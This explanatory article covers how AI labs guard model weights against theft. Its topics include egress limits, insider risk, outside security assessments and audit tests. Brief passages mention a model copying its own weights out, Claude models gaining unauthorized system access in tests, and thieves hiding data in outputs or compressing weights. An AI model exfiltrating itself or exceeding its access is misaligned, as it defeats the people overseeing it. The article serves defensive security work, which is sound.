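That report lists ten controls, and several address weaknesses that the earlier thieves exploited. Staff log in with hardware security keys, so a password from an infostealer log would not be enough. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can reach systems with weights, which rules out a contractor's gaming laptop. The storage service blocks attempts to write weights to locations outside the company's perimeter. The company also rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved networks, even if the credentials are genuine. A rule like this would probably have stopped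 Thompson's requests through Tor.

Privileged cloud identities must also reauthenticate every hour. Transferring a 2-terabyte model at 1 gigabit per second takes much longer than that, four and a half hours, and a bandwidth limit would lengthen the transfer further.

The same measures also help guard against the models themselves. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the ways to block harmful actions by the company's own models, and the February edition considers the possibility that a model might copy itself out. A bandwidth limit applies to a model copying its own weights as well as to a human thief.

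### How strict a limit can be

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a research paper, explains the appeal of egress limits. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The paper also acknowledges a drawback, because customers need the model's answers and those have to leave as well.

Suppose a service sends answers to a million people at once, at 200 bytes per second each, and its model's weights take up 2 terabytes. The answers total 1.6 gigabits per second. A single cap around the whole service would be useless, because a cap high enough for the answers would also let the weights out in 2 hours 47 minutes. If 1,000 groups of servers share the work and each has its own cap, a group needs only 1.6 megabits per second, and copying the weights out through one group would take 116 days. These figures are invented, but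 they show why it matters so much where a company installs the limit. The paper suggests compressing the answers, since text shrinks far more than weights generally do, and then tightening the limit.

Model weights can be compressed to some extent, and according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), this could make theft considerably more feasible. A company that sets its limit on outbound data by the full size of the files therefore has less margin than it thinks.

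*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for RAND's highest security level, calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave, so that the limit holds even if an attack goes undetected. The standard explicitly assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If it isn't, the company needs other controls. The standard recommends keeping systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the protected area, so that less data has to cross the boundary.

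RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further and proposes data centres for running models that are designed around the problem. They would use strictly separated systems and data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. This would limit connectivity and keep operators from freely changing the software, which would be very hard for a company that constantly updates its models and serving programs.

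### What the companies say in 2026, and what outsiders say

Anthropic's February report puts state attackers who use novel methods outside the scope of ASL-3, along with "sophisticated insiders". The August report keeps that scope, according to the security blog's commentary, and adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard. Anthropic can speak with more authority about its own defences than about those of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

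Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse, for three reasons. New computing capacity is coming from providers whose security varies. Better AI models strengthen attackers faster than defences improve. And as companies close off other ways of getting at a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3). That would be enough against most criminals but not against a capable state. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had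 made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

The objection is fair, because an outside observer may miss good controls as easily as bad ones. But Anthropic's own documents suggest a similar level. RAND's third category includes insider threats, while Anthropic excludes a large group of insiders it calls sophisticated. An insider counts as sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access. This definition is based on access rather than skill, and it covers the staff who could do the most damage.

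thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary that otherwise praises the company's candour, finds it unacceptable that theft by states is still out of scope now that Anthropic holds a stronger unreleased model. Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Those measures could also slow the development of new models. A company that accepts the delay while its rivals don't may fall behind them, which is a reason for Anne Neuberger's view that governments should require the labs to do more. Neuberger is a former US deputy national security adviser.

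### Insiders, slow leaks and other ways to lose a model

An egress limit restricts only the connections where a company has installed it. It doesn't stop someone who can physically access the machines or who has the authority to change the limit. Two-person approval helps against a lone employee or a single stolen login, unless the two people cooperate or the second approves requests out of habit.

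Settings can also be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The models had reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The incidents did not involve stealing weights, but as with Capital One's firewall, a network barrier did not work as its owners assumed.

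A patient thief is harder to stop. If an egress limit lets a full copy out in 185 days and the company never notices, the limit only delays the theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the answers leaving a server are ones the model would have produced, since hiding data in the answers would alter them. The paper treats egress limits as a complement to this check. It also recommends that every outgoing message match an incoming request and that companies verify their customers' identities.

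None of these controls stops people from learning a model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer collects large numbers of another model's outputs and trains its own model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies were doing this to leading American models. The outputs leave through the normal service at normal speed. The resulting model is an imitation rather than a copy, but it may be good enough for some purposes.

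The methods used to develop a model can also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that someone may pick up some of it from a glance at a screen. Weights, by contrast, are a definite set of files, so a company can know where they should be.

### Checking the claims

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The August report repeats Anthropic's list of ten controls, but the company has redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The February list had one marked redaction, in the rule on two-person approval. Anthropic may have found more gaps since then, or become more willing to admit them. There is good reason to keep such details from thieves, but the secrecy also prevents customers and legislators from judging how serious the gaps are.

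Independent review has been limited too. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, which deals mainly with other risks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that they worked only from the company's internal report. They therefore read descriptions of controls but did not test them. They also say that Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future.

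A RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries lists verification and enforcement among the things such rules need. Auditors can check the security of model weights with some unusually simple tests. They could try to read a model file with an identity that should not have access, repeat the request from an unapproved network, and measure how fast they can transfer a large dummy file out. Capital One could have discovered the fault in the access role assigned to its firewall by running the first test on its own storage buckets.
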